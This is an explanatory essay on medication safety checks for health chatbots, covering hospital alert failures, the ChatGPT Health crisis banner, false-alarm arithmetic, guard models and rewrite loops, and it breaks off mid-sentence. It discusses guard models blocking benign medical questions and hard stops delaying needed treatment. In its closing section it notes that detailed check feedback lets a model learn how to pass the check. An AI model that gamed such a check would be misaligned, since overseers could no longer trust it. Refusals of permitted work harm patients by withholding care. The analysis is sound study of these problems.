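Missing medical knowledge explains little of this. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, scored 94% on the Leapfrog test with every alert switched on and no hospital adjustments. Hospitals that used the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

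| Kind of order | Medi-Span with every alert on | Average hospital using Medi-Span, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |

Two authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, but the wide spread in hospitals' scores supports their explanation that hospitals configure the product differently. Health record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In 2024, one group of 16 hospitals that used the same record software and drug database had scores from 26% to 89%.

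Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off, because a product that shows every possible alert also shows many false ones. So 94% is the most the database can detect, and the figure is of little help in deciding how a hospital should set it up.

Hospitals did better than the database only on wrong routes. For these errors, many hospitals remove the dangerous option from the ordering menu instead of relying on an alert. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can kill if injected into the spinal fluid, so some hospitals let prescribers order it only for injection into a vein. A chatbot that writes free text has no such menu, although software that submits prescriptions on a patient's behalf does.

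A chatbot developer who licenses a good drug database will face the same choices about which alerts to show. The vendor's test results don't measure how many dangers the finished product catches, so the developer has to run dangerous test cases through it and count how many it flags.

### Dangers that depend on the patient

The weakest hospital rules are mostly those that need more facts about the patient. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedGuardBench* that any medication check must include such facts. A 400 mg dose of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has kidney disease or takes warfarin. A check that reads only the prescription must give all these people the same result, so it either misses the danger to some or blocks a safe drug for others.

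The ordinary check is a function f(Q) of the prescription alone, where Q includes the diagnosis, dose, duration and notes. The proposed alternative, f(P, Q), adds a patient profile P of 20 fields, including current drugs, allergies, organ function and pregnancy. It identifies which of 17 kinds of risk apply and returns "safe" only if none does.

To test this, Khosravi and colleagues had a Claude model write 5,001 scenarios about 87 common drugs, using two drug references. About half of the safe scenarios look dangerous at first sight. Five medical students reviewed roughly a tenth of the scenarios and agreed closely on the verdicts. The drugs in the test set did not appear in training, so a model could not pass by memorising verdicts about particular drugs.

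Without special training, models made little use of the profile, and removing it barely changed their accuracy. Llama Guard 2, a general-purpose guard model, flagged 97.4% of the dangerous prescriptions but also 80.3% of the safe ones. The team's training with profiles made models 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same training without them. The most accurate of these models flagged 96.0% of the dangerous prescriptions and 7.2% of the safe ones.

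The paper concludes that medication safety needs a check that depends on the patient, "not a fixed rule". The results support the need for a patient-dependent check better than they support ruling out fixed rules. The warfarin rule above is fixed, but its verdict still depends on the patient because the patient's drugs are one of its inputs. The scenarios also come from documented constraints in drug references, which is the kind of knowledge people already write into rules. The results do count against any check, learned or hand-written, that uses only the text of the advice. For a consumer chatbot, the harder problem is filling in the 20 fields.

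Hospitals also struggle to keep these facts complete. According to Co and colleagues, most find it difficult to keep an accurate record of patients' pregnancy status, and alerts about drugs that harm a fetus cannot fire without one. In one study reviewed by Légat and colleagues, staff had only partly filled in 114 of 117 allergy boxes in hospital notes and had left the other three empty.

An empty allergy box could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. Software needs separate values for these, but only one of the five coding systems compared in another study had a code for "allergies unknown". The rule for warfarin has the same weakness if the developer stores a patient's drugs as a simple list. The rule would then raise no flag when the list is empty, although the chatbot should ask which drugs the patient takes.

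Recorded facts can also be wrong. Another study from the review looked at patients whose skin tests had shown they were not allergic to penicillin. Of the 55 who returned to the same medical centre within a year, 20 had a penicillin allergy put back on their record without a proper reason. Such errors cause false flags, in addition to the flags missed when a record omits an allergy.

### Outdated lists and rules that stop working

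Every rule about a drug depends on a list of codes, which needs updating when drug companies launch products that belong on it. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical centre with a rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand called Equetro was launched, staff added it to the ordering menu but not to the rule. Doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminders, though the rule still worked for the older brands.

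Lists that update themselves can fail as well. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not yet taking a drug to help them quit. The software recognised such drugs by their ingredients, including varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically counted it as a smoking treatment. Smokers who used the spray no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers found the problem after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondered whether his own hospital's lists included it.

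The same paper describes a case closer to warfarin, in which an organisation had a rule against prescribing two blood thinners at once. A general setting made the software ignore duplicates that a patient takes by different routes. This makes sense for a shampoo and a tablet with the same ingredient, but it also meant that no alert appeared when a patient on an oral blood thinner was prescribed an injectable one.

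Some rules stop working even though nothing has changed in medicine. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One affected a reminder to test the thyroid of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The reminder still appeared for existing patients, who kept the old code, but not for new ones, who would not have needed a test for a year anyway. The number of reminders therefore fell so gradually that the fault lasted until February 2013, when a researcher tried to demonstrate the reminder and it did not appear. From the usual pattern of alerts, the team estimated that 9,774 reminders were missing.

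Another of the four rules prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone, probably by accident, added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without saying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, which disabled the rule for 850 days. The hospital's change log had no record of the edit, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it. The team estimated that about 177,000 alerts never appeared, although the number of children affected was much smaller because one child could trigger the same alert many times.

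Faults that produce too many alerts are found much sooner. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, doctors saw suggestions to order mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy, and many of them reported it immediately. Doctors rarely report a missing alert because they don't know it should have appeared.

These failures also occurred outside Boston. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey for the 2016 paper, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative. The 2018 paper collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, including 18 in which the rule failed to fire when it should have and 33 in which it fired when it shouldn't have. Since users reported 37 of the 68, the collection probably understates how often rules fail to fire.

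Wright and colleagues recommend retesting all rules in the live system after any change, including rules that nobody meant to touch, and monitoring how often each one fires. The 2018 collection describes a hospital where a fault cut off an external service that judged orders for medical scans. No doctor complained, but automatic monitoring caught the fault because alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero. A rule that rarely fires can't be monitored this way, because a week without flags is normal. For the warfarin rule, a developer could instead send the chatbot a test conversation about Coumadin and Bactrim every day and confirm that a flag appears.

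### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written patient cases. They ran each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

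The study mainly tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care, but the team also noticed a problem with a safeguard, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though normal results do not make such thoughts less dangerous. The laboratory values may not be the only cause, because the template in the study's supplement shows that the longer message also included vital signs and a line saying that the results had just arrived in the patient's online portal.

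The team then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts and combined them with two from the original set. Each of the seven scenarios had one version with test results and one without, and the 14 versions produced 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once in only 4 of the 14 versions, and the counts in the supplement add up to 41 responses with the banner out of 224.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared more reliably for people at lower risk. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the banner is unreliable. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method, but all 23 came from a single scenario.

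OpenAI has not disclosed how the banner works. An outside expert quoted by Medical Brief, a health news site, said it was unclear what guardrails the company had introduced. A simple search for phrases about overdose would probably have triggered the banner for both versions of the message about pills, since both described the same thoughts. A learned classifier therefore seems more likely, but that is a guess. The test shows that the trigger is unreliable, but not necessarily that a rule is at fault.

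An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is supposed to refer suicidal users to 988 in the same way as ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds* reports that the company welcomes independent research. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, said in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the team would test updated versions.

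Nobody seems to have published a retest of the banner by early December. The closest later evidence is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers. That is encouraging about the newer model's advice, but it does not show whether the banner now appears when it should.

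### Rules that define their own limits

No rule base will cover every danger, but it can make clear which cases it doesn't cover. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to do this for antibiotics that a doctor must choose before laboratory tests have identified the infection. The system either recommends a class of antibiotic or explicitly abstains.

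The system first checks that the required facts are present and consistent. Clinical rules then find suitable classes of antibiotic, and a separate set of rules can veto them, for example because a drug that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria would do. If the system abstains, it gives one of five reasons:

- required information is missing;
- the patient has a risk that the rules can't assess;
- the facts trigger rules that contradict each other;
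- the case is on a list of exclusions;
- some doubt remains, and the design prefers caution.

The last reason is vague for a deterministic system, because someone still has to write down exactly what counts as doubt.

Gárate and colleagues propose testing such a system on a fixed set of invented cases, each with an expected answer. Abstaining counts as correct when the rules call for it. The test also records how often the system gives a recommendation and why it abstains in the other cases. Like the proofs about the mental-health rules, the test can't reveal a danger the rule-writers overlooked, and it doesn't measure whether patients do better.

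A check around a chatbot has to do more than abstain. When the antibiotic system abstains, the doctor gets no recommendation, but when a check abstains, the model's draft will still reach the patient unless the software intervenes. The check therefore needs a result such as "not checked" alongside "flag" and "no flag". If a patient asks about an antibiotic and the check has no rules about kidney disease, the chatbot could tell the patient that it has checked only for a warfarin interaction and that a pharmacist should check the rest.

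## Why most flags can be false even when a check is accurate

Suppose a check flags 95% of dangerous answers and leaves alone 95% of safe ones. Most of its flags can still be wrong, because a chatbot gives far more safe answers than dangerous ones. If 2% of 10,000 answers are dangerous, the check flags 190 of those 200. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 safe answers, or 490. Only 190 of the 680 flags (28%) are therefore correct. If 0.5% of answers are dangerous, about 9% of the flags are correct.

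### The predictive-value formula

Let s be the check's sensitivity, c its specificity and p the share of answers that are dangerous. The check correctly flags a share sp of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − c)(1 − p). Dividing the real flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value:

```
positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))
```

Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives the odds that a flag is real:

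```
odds = p / (1 − p)  ×  s / (1 − c)
```

The check is 19 times as likely to flag a dangerous answer as a safe one (s/(1 − c) = 0.95/0.05 = 19). But at p = 2% there are 49 safe answers for every dangerous one, so the odds that a flagged answer is dangerous are only 19 to 49.

When danger is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. At p = 0.5%, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flags that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 32%. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting thresholds for classifiers, gives an example from email security. A team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and its filter catches 90% of the phishing and misfires on 1% of legitimate mail. Analysts then have to read about 500 legitimate emails a day as well as 450 phishing attempts, and catching more phishing would not reduce the 500.

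*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for made-up citations in research papers, has a more extreme example. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. The formula implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. This ratio, s/(1 − c), doesn't depend on p, so a test set full of bad citations can still show which tool has the best ratio, but not what share of its flags will be correct in use.

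When a model reviewed UK patients' medicines, 94.5% of its flags were correct, but 206 of the 277 patients in that test had a real problem. In a population where only 2% of patients had a real problem, about 11% of its flags would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

Specificity can also change with the subject of the questions. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a learned filter on harmless questions put to several language models. With five of them, the filter wrongly flagged 3.1% to 13.7% of the health questions but at most about 1.2% of the legal ones. A developer who tested the filter on legal questions and then installed it in a medical chatbot would get far more false alarms than expected.

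### How false alarms add up

Most systems run many rules on each answer. Suppose a system has ten rules, and each misfires independently on 1% of safe answers. The chance that a safe answer passes all ten is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so 9.6% of safe answers get at least one false flag. With 100 such rules, 63% would. To keep the share of safe answers flagged by ten rules at 1%, each rule could misfire on only about 0.1% of them.

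Real rules are rarely independent. If one awkward sentence tends to set off several of them, the combined false-positive rate is lower than it would be for independent rules. If they never misfire on the same answer, ten rules with a 1% false-positive rate each reach exactly 10%. A developer who tests each rule separately will see a specificity of 99% and may not notice that the specificity of the whole set is much lower.

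Some rules also produce useless flags far more often than others. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes 20 hand-written rules that screen hospital patients for dangerous drug situations. About 20% of all alerts led staff to change a treatment or add monitoring. The figure was 50% for the rule about high blood lactate in patients taking metformin, a diabetes drug. It was zero for the rule about low blood sugar in patients taking drugs that lower it, because staff were already dealing with the problem every time. Those alerts were factually correct, so a test of the rule's logic would count them as successes.

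At the Leuven hospital, the combination of an oral and an injected blood thinner produced almost half of the very severe interaction alerts. When pharmacists there reviewed alerts that prescribers had overridden, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, according to Van De Sijpe and colleagues. This figure excludes alerts that prescribers accepted, so it is not a predictive value for all alerts.

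### How often model advice is dangerous

To predict how many flags will be real, a developer needs a value for p, and published estimates vary widely. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's medical advice could cause severe harm if someone treated it as complete and followed it. The current version, with results from 2026, uses 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for help. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

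These rates come from hard cases, so they don't describe ordinary chatbot use. Physicians picked candidates with enough detail and clinical significance from a database of 4,356 consultations, and specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten fields. A doctor had already found each case hard enough to ask about. The 37% rate for doing nothing also shows how unusual the cases are, since most people who ask a chatbot about a cold would be fine without an answer. The automatic grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the model had only implied it. But an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed, which lowers the rates. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as real-world event rates.

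More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A rule that flags dangerous drug pairs can't catch these. If roughly a fifth of the errors are harmful suggestions, p for a check on suggestions would be about 0.6% to 5%, even on these difficult cases. A rule can catch a particular omission, such as a missing crisis number, but omissions in general are much harder to detect. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether medical answers were complete. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review over 90% of all answers, so the flags would have given them almost no information.

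Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied ordinary use by collecting the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of conversations scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk, and 4.4% to 6.0% got the lowest score. Conversations about managing a condition were high-risk much more often (40% to 48%) than those about general health information (8% to 12%).

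One of the researchers also read 128 high-risk conversations and found unsafe guidance on medication or dosage in 18. Extrapolating to the whole collection suggests that about 3% of health conversations contain such guidance. A medication rule would probably flag fewer, because this category includes doses that were given without proper safeguards but may have been correct.

These figures are hard to convert into a p for a current chatbot because the participants were crowdworkers, the conversations date from 2022, and a check usually runs on single answers, which are less often dangerous than whole conversations. The Gemini judge can also wrongly flag safe conversations. If it flagged 95% of dangerous conversations and 10% of safe ones, a measured rate of 22% would mean a true rate of about 14%. The researcher who read the 128 conversations found a concrete fault in every one, which is some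 evidence against an error that large.

The danger also depends on how much information the judge has about the user. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the judge what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share among those users rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. In one case, advice to do heavy exercises looked safe until the judge had the user's history, which included surgery on the small intestine.

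Small trials can't measure precisely how rare dangerous conversations are. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before a clinic visit. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. But the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints, which probably made dangerous conversations rarer. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). With the 95% check, about 37% of flags would be real at p = 3%, but only 2% at p = 0.1%.

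Crisis checks look for the rarest cases. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a check caught 95% of these messages, more than half of its flags would be false once it also flagged more than about one in 2,000 of the other messages. Replies that should include a crisis number but don't must be even rarer.

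| Source of the rate | p | Share of flags that are real, if s = c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, worst model | 24.6% | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues, best model | 2.9% | 36% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, high-risk conversations | 20.6–26.3% | 83–87% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, lowest score only | 4.4–6.0% | 47–55% |
| OpenAI's estimate, messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.05% | 1% |

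### Guard models on medical questions

The same arithmetic applies to guard models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several on 1,100 high-risk medical requests, about topics like covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and on 1,000 benign questions from a US medical exam. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model, blocked 1,085 of the high-risk requests (98.6%) and 74 of the benign questions (7.4%). OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 506 of the high-risk requests (46.0%) and 2 of the benign questions (0.2%).

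On the test set, 94% of Llama Guard's blocks were right, because more than half of the requests were high-risk. If 1% of requests were high-risk, the share would fall to about 12%:

```
0.986 × 0.01 / (0.986 × 0.01 + 0.074 × 0.99) = 0.12
```

Out of 10,000 requests, the check would block about 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 733 safe ones. OpenAI's tool would block 46 of the dangerous requests and 20 safe ones, so about 70% of its blocks would be right. Which is better depends on how much harm comes from missing a dangerous request compared with blocking a safe one.

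The 70% is very uncertain because it is based on two wrongly blocked questions. A 95% confidence range for the tool's false-alarm rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which puts the share of correct blocks between 39% and 95%. An appendix also slightly contradicts the paper's other figures, giving false-alarm rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for OpenAI's tool, which would raise their shares of correct blocks to about 13% and 82%. For two other guard models in the same table, the percentages don't match the counts printed beside them, so their shares can't be calculated reliably from it.

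Exam questions are a poor substitute for what patients write. Llama Guard blocked one benign question about which infusion rates of two sedating drugs suppress breathing in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent it. Patients rarely ask that, so the false-alarm rate for a consumer chatbot could be quite different. The high-risk requests were also mostly attempts to cause harm, so the test doesn't show how well a guard model would detect bad advice about warfarin given to an innocent patient.

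### How much harm a check can prevent

A real flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and several steps have to succeed before it can appear at all. The share of dangerous answers that a check stops is a product of four numbers:

```
share stopped = rule coverage × extraction success × rule sensitivity × chance of action
```

In the warfarin example, coverage means that someone has written a rule for the antibiotic, and extraction means that the software recognises "Coumadin" and "Bactrim". Rule sensitivity is the chance the rule then fires. The last number is the chance that the software or the patient acts on the flag. If these four probabilities are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, the check stops 34% of dangerous answers. A perfect rule would raise this only to 36%, while raising the chance of action to 0.9 would raise it to 62%.

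Each number must describe only the cases that passed the previous step. Multiplying averages from separate studies can mislead if, for example, the dangers that rules cover are also the easiest to extract. Override rates also don't directly give the chance of action. Prescribers in Leuven overrode most of the very severe alerts, but many of those alerts were false.

The first three numbers multiply to 0.684, which is the sensitivity of the whole check. With a specificity of 95% and p = 2%, lowering the sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.684 reduces the share of flags that are real from 28% to 22%.

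False flags also do harm when people act on them and lose advice they needed. In the example with 200 dangerous answers out of 10,000, the check stops 68 dangerous answers and raises 490 false flags. If people act on half of the false flags, 245 people lose safe advice. Suppose each loss does 5% as much harm, on average, as following a dangerous answer. The losses then do as much harm as following about 12 dangerous answers, so the net benefit is the same as stopping about 56 of the 200, or 28%. If only 0.5% of answers were dangerous, the net benefit would be about 9%. At that lower rate, the check would do more harm than good if each loss did 10% as much harm as following a dangerous answer.

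Stopping a dangerous answer also does not always prevent an injury, because many people who follow bad advice come to no harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study of hospital alerts that prescribers had overridden. For drug interactions, there was usually no recorded harm even when the prescriber should have heeded the alert. There were 11.4 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 alerts when the override was inappropriate, and 2.0 when it was appropriate.

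### When a flag is worth showing

A flag can be worth showing even if it is probably false, provided the danger is serious enough. Let q be the chance that it is real. Let H be the average harm prevented when someone acts on a real flag, and L the average harm done when someone acts on a false one. If people are equally likely to act on both, the flag does more good than harm when qH is greater than (1 − q)L, which gives:

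```
q > L / (H + L)
```

If H is 20 times L, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A check whose flags are 90% false would pass easily.

Every flag also takes some attention, even if nobody acts on it. Call this cost k, and the chance of action a. The threshold becomes:

```
q > (L + k/a) / (H + L)
```

If k is a tenth of L and people act on half of the flags, the threshold rises only to about 6%. But if alert fatigue reduces that share to 5%, the threshold rises to 14%. Flags worth showing to attentive readers may therefore not be worth showing once most people ignore them.

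Leaving attention aside again, the odds formula turns the threshold into a minimum rate of dangerous answers:

```
p / (1 − p) > (L / H) × (1 − c) / s
```

With H at 20 times L, a specificity of 95% and the overall sensitivity of 68.4%, the check is worth running if more than about 0.36% of answers are dangerous. This threshold depends heavily on what the check does when it flags an answer. Adding a crisis number to a harmless reply does the user very little harm, so a check that does this can be worthwhile even when nearly all its flags are false. Replacing the whole reply can do much more harm, and is then worthwhile only if dangerous answers are more common or the rule is more specific.

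## What happens when a check fires

A check that fires by mistake does the patient no harm if it only adds an entry to a log, but if it blocks a prescription, it can leave an infection untreated.

### From a silent log to a refusal

Prescribing software has six main responses, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Action | What happens | Who bears the cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Log silently | The software records the flag and shows nothing | Staff who later read the log |
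| Show a passive notice | A message appears that the prescriber can ignore | The prescriber, who has slightly more to read |
| Interrupt | The prescriber must dismiss a window before going on | The prescriber, who loses time and concentration |
| Demand a reason | The prescriber must also choose or type a reason | The prescriber, who loses more time |
| Require approval | The order goes ahead only if someone else agrees | The prescriber, the approver and the waiting patient |
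| Refuse | The order can't go ahead | The patient, who may not get a drug they need |

A check that only writes to a log, without changing what the user sees, doesn't protect anyone at the time, but it lets a developer see, before switching on a new rule, how often it would fire.

Writers often call the middle actions "soft stops" and the last two "hard stops", but definitions vary. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement. A Yale University review, summarised in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, uses "soft stop" for alerts that require a reason.

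People may still override a check when they have to give a reason or get approval. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a Japanese hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. Doctors overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%), with repeats merged. They also had to select a reason, and nearly all chose "others". The study found no recorded harm from the overridden combinations, so many of the overrides may have been reasonable. With only 111 cases, though, the true rate of harm could still be almost 3%. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert and accidentally cancelled the order.

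A check on generated text has five more options.

| Action | What the user gets | Who bears the cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Append a line | The draft plus a fixed sentence | The user, who reads an unnecessary sentence |
| Send back for rewriting | A changed draft, after a delay | The user, who waits and may lose useful details, and the developer, who pays for more computing |
| Pass to a person | An answer after someone has reviewed it | The reviewer and the waiting user |
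| Replace | A standard message | The user, who loses the answer |
| Withhold | No answer | The user, who gets nothing in its place |

Appending a warning to the draft is easy but leaves the dangerous advice in place. If the draft recommends Bactrim to someone on warfarin, a final sentence about asking a pharmacist may not stop them from taking tablets they have at home. Withholding the advice does less harm when a professional can take over, as pharmacy staff can when Amazon Pharmacy's system withholds a suggested direction for a label.

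### The trial of a near hard stop on warfarin

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near hard stop on the drug pair from the warfarin example, in a randomized trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. As Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, the control group kept the usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist who noticed the combination. Clinicians in the intervention group instead saw a window that blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

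Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

| | Near hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians whose orders met the rule | 55 | 45 |
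| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (in the usual-practice group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The team found that the near hard stop cut the odds of reordering by 88%, after adjusting for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same person. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

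The percentages are of alerts, not patients, and each clinician who saw the alert saw it 3.5 times on average. The ten-minute limit probably also favours the alert, because a pharmacist who phoned half an hour later could still have stopped the combination.

Each month, the researchers looked for treatment that the alert had wrongly delayed or stopped. They found four cases:

- one patient got the antibiotic three days late;
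- a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic they needed to prevent an infection;
- one patient got warfarin a day late;
- another got warfarin three days late.

The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from a control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

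Four patients are about 8% of the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, a high rate of delay even if none of the four came to harm. But the trial didn't measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, and with about a hundred affected patients it was probably too small to detect a difference in bleeding. Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and say that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

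According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call after the trial. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Strom called the interaction one of the very few "that have been shown to matter". So even when a danger is well documented, a hard stop will block some orders that are right for the patient.

### Other evidence on harm from stopping treatment

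*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists one study in which patients did worse after an alert. In *Effect of an E-Prescription Intervention on the Adherence to Surgical Chemoprophylaxis Duration*, Kostourou, Samiotis and colleagues (2023) followed heart-surgery patients at a Greek hospital where doctors often gave preventive antibiotics for too long. The hospital added a reminder to its prescribing software and limited the amount dispensed to a 48-hour supply. The share of patients who received antibiotics for no more than 48 hours rose from 4.0% to 15.4%. Surgical wound infections also rose, from 11 of 400 patients (2.8%) to 40 of 680 (5.9%).

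The alert probably did not cause most of this increase. The average course shortened only from 5.1 days to 4.6. If the extra infections had occurred only among the additional patients kept to 48 hours, the shorter course would have had to cause an infection in more than a quarter of them. Earlier research found no benefit from continuing past 48 hours. The patients in the later period were also more often obese (25.6% versus 17.0%), diabetic (41.3% versus 33.3%) and current or former smokers (37.1% versus 26.3%). Still, a hospital that measured only antibiotic use would have recorded a success and missed the rise in infections.

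The Yale review covers 32 articles on hard stops and is more positive. TechTarget reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how staff delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, which a designer would most need to know.

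Three of the ten studies that looked at users' experience found poor acceptance and workarounds. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. Entering a false value is worse than an ordinary override, because the value stays in the record and other rules may rely on it.

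### When the reader is a patient

A clinician in the Philadelphia trial could call the pharmacy, but a patient whose chatbot refuses to discuss the antibiotic has nobody in the conversation who can lift the refusal. The patient can easily get around it, though, by asking again without mentioning warfarin. Without that fact, the interaction rule can't fire, and the new answer may recommend the antibiotic with no warning.

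The patient may also need this antibiotic because the bacteria resist the alternatives or the patient is allergic to them. A doctor can then prescribe it and check the patient's blood more often. If the doctor has already done so and the patient only wants to know how to take the tablets, a refusal could delay treatment, as the near hard stop did.

Two of the four delays in the trial involved warfarin, because the alert fired on whichever drug the clinician ordered second. A patient who reads only that the two drugs must not be combined might make a more dangerous mistake and stop taking warfarin, which could lead to a clot.

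A better response would remove the suggestion to take the antibiotic and keep the rest of the answer. It would explain that the combination can cause bleeding, tell the patient not to stop warfarin without medical advice, and urge them to contact a doctor or pharmacist promptly because the infection still needs treatment. A developer can write this message in advance for a known drug pair. A false flag then does much less harm than it would with a refusal, because a patient whose doctor has approved the combination loses little more than the time it takes to confirm this.

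### The rewrite loop

For dangers without a prepared message, the software can have a language model rewrite the draft. In *PolicyMem* (2026), a learned assessor identifies the policies that the draft most seriously breaks. A rewriting model then uses the user's question, the draft and those policies to write a new version, aiming to remove the violations while keeping the helpful content. The same assessor checks the new version. If the draft still fails after a set number of attempts, the user gets a standard refusal.

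*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a similar loop for patients' questions. One evaluator scores the clinical risk of an answer and another scores the risk that it contains made-up claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. After three failed attempts, it refuses, for example by advising the patient to consult a professional. *RAIL Guard* (2026) also gives the rewriting model the failed checks and the reasons they failed, and can return a blocked action to an AI agent so the agent can change its plan.

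Specific feedback makes a useful correction more likely, but it also gives the model information about how to pass the check. Suppose the warfarin rule flags a draft that recommends Bactrim. The model could rewrite it in several ways:

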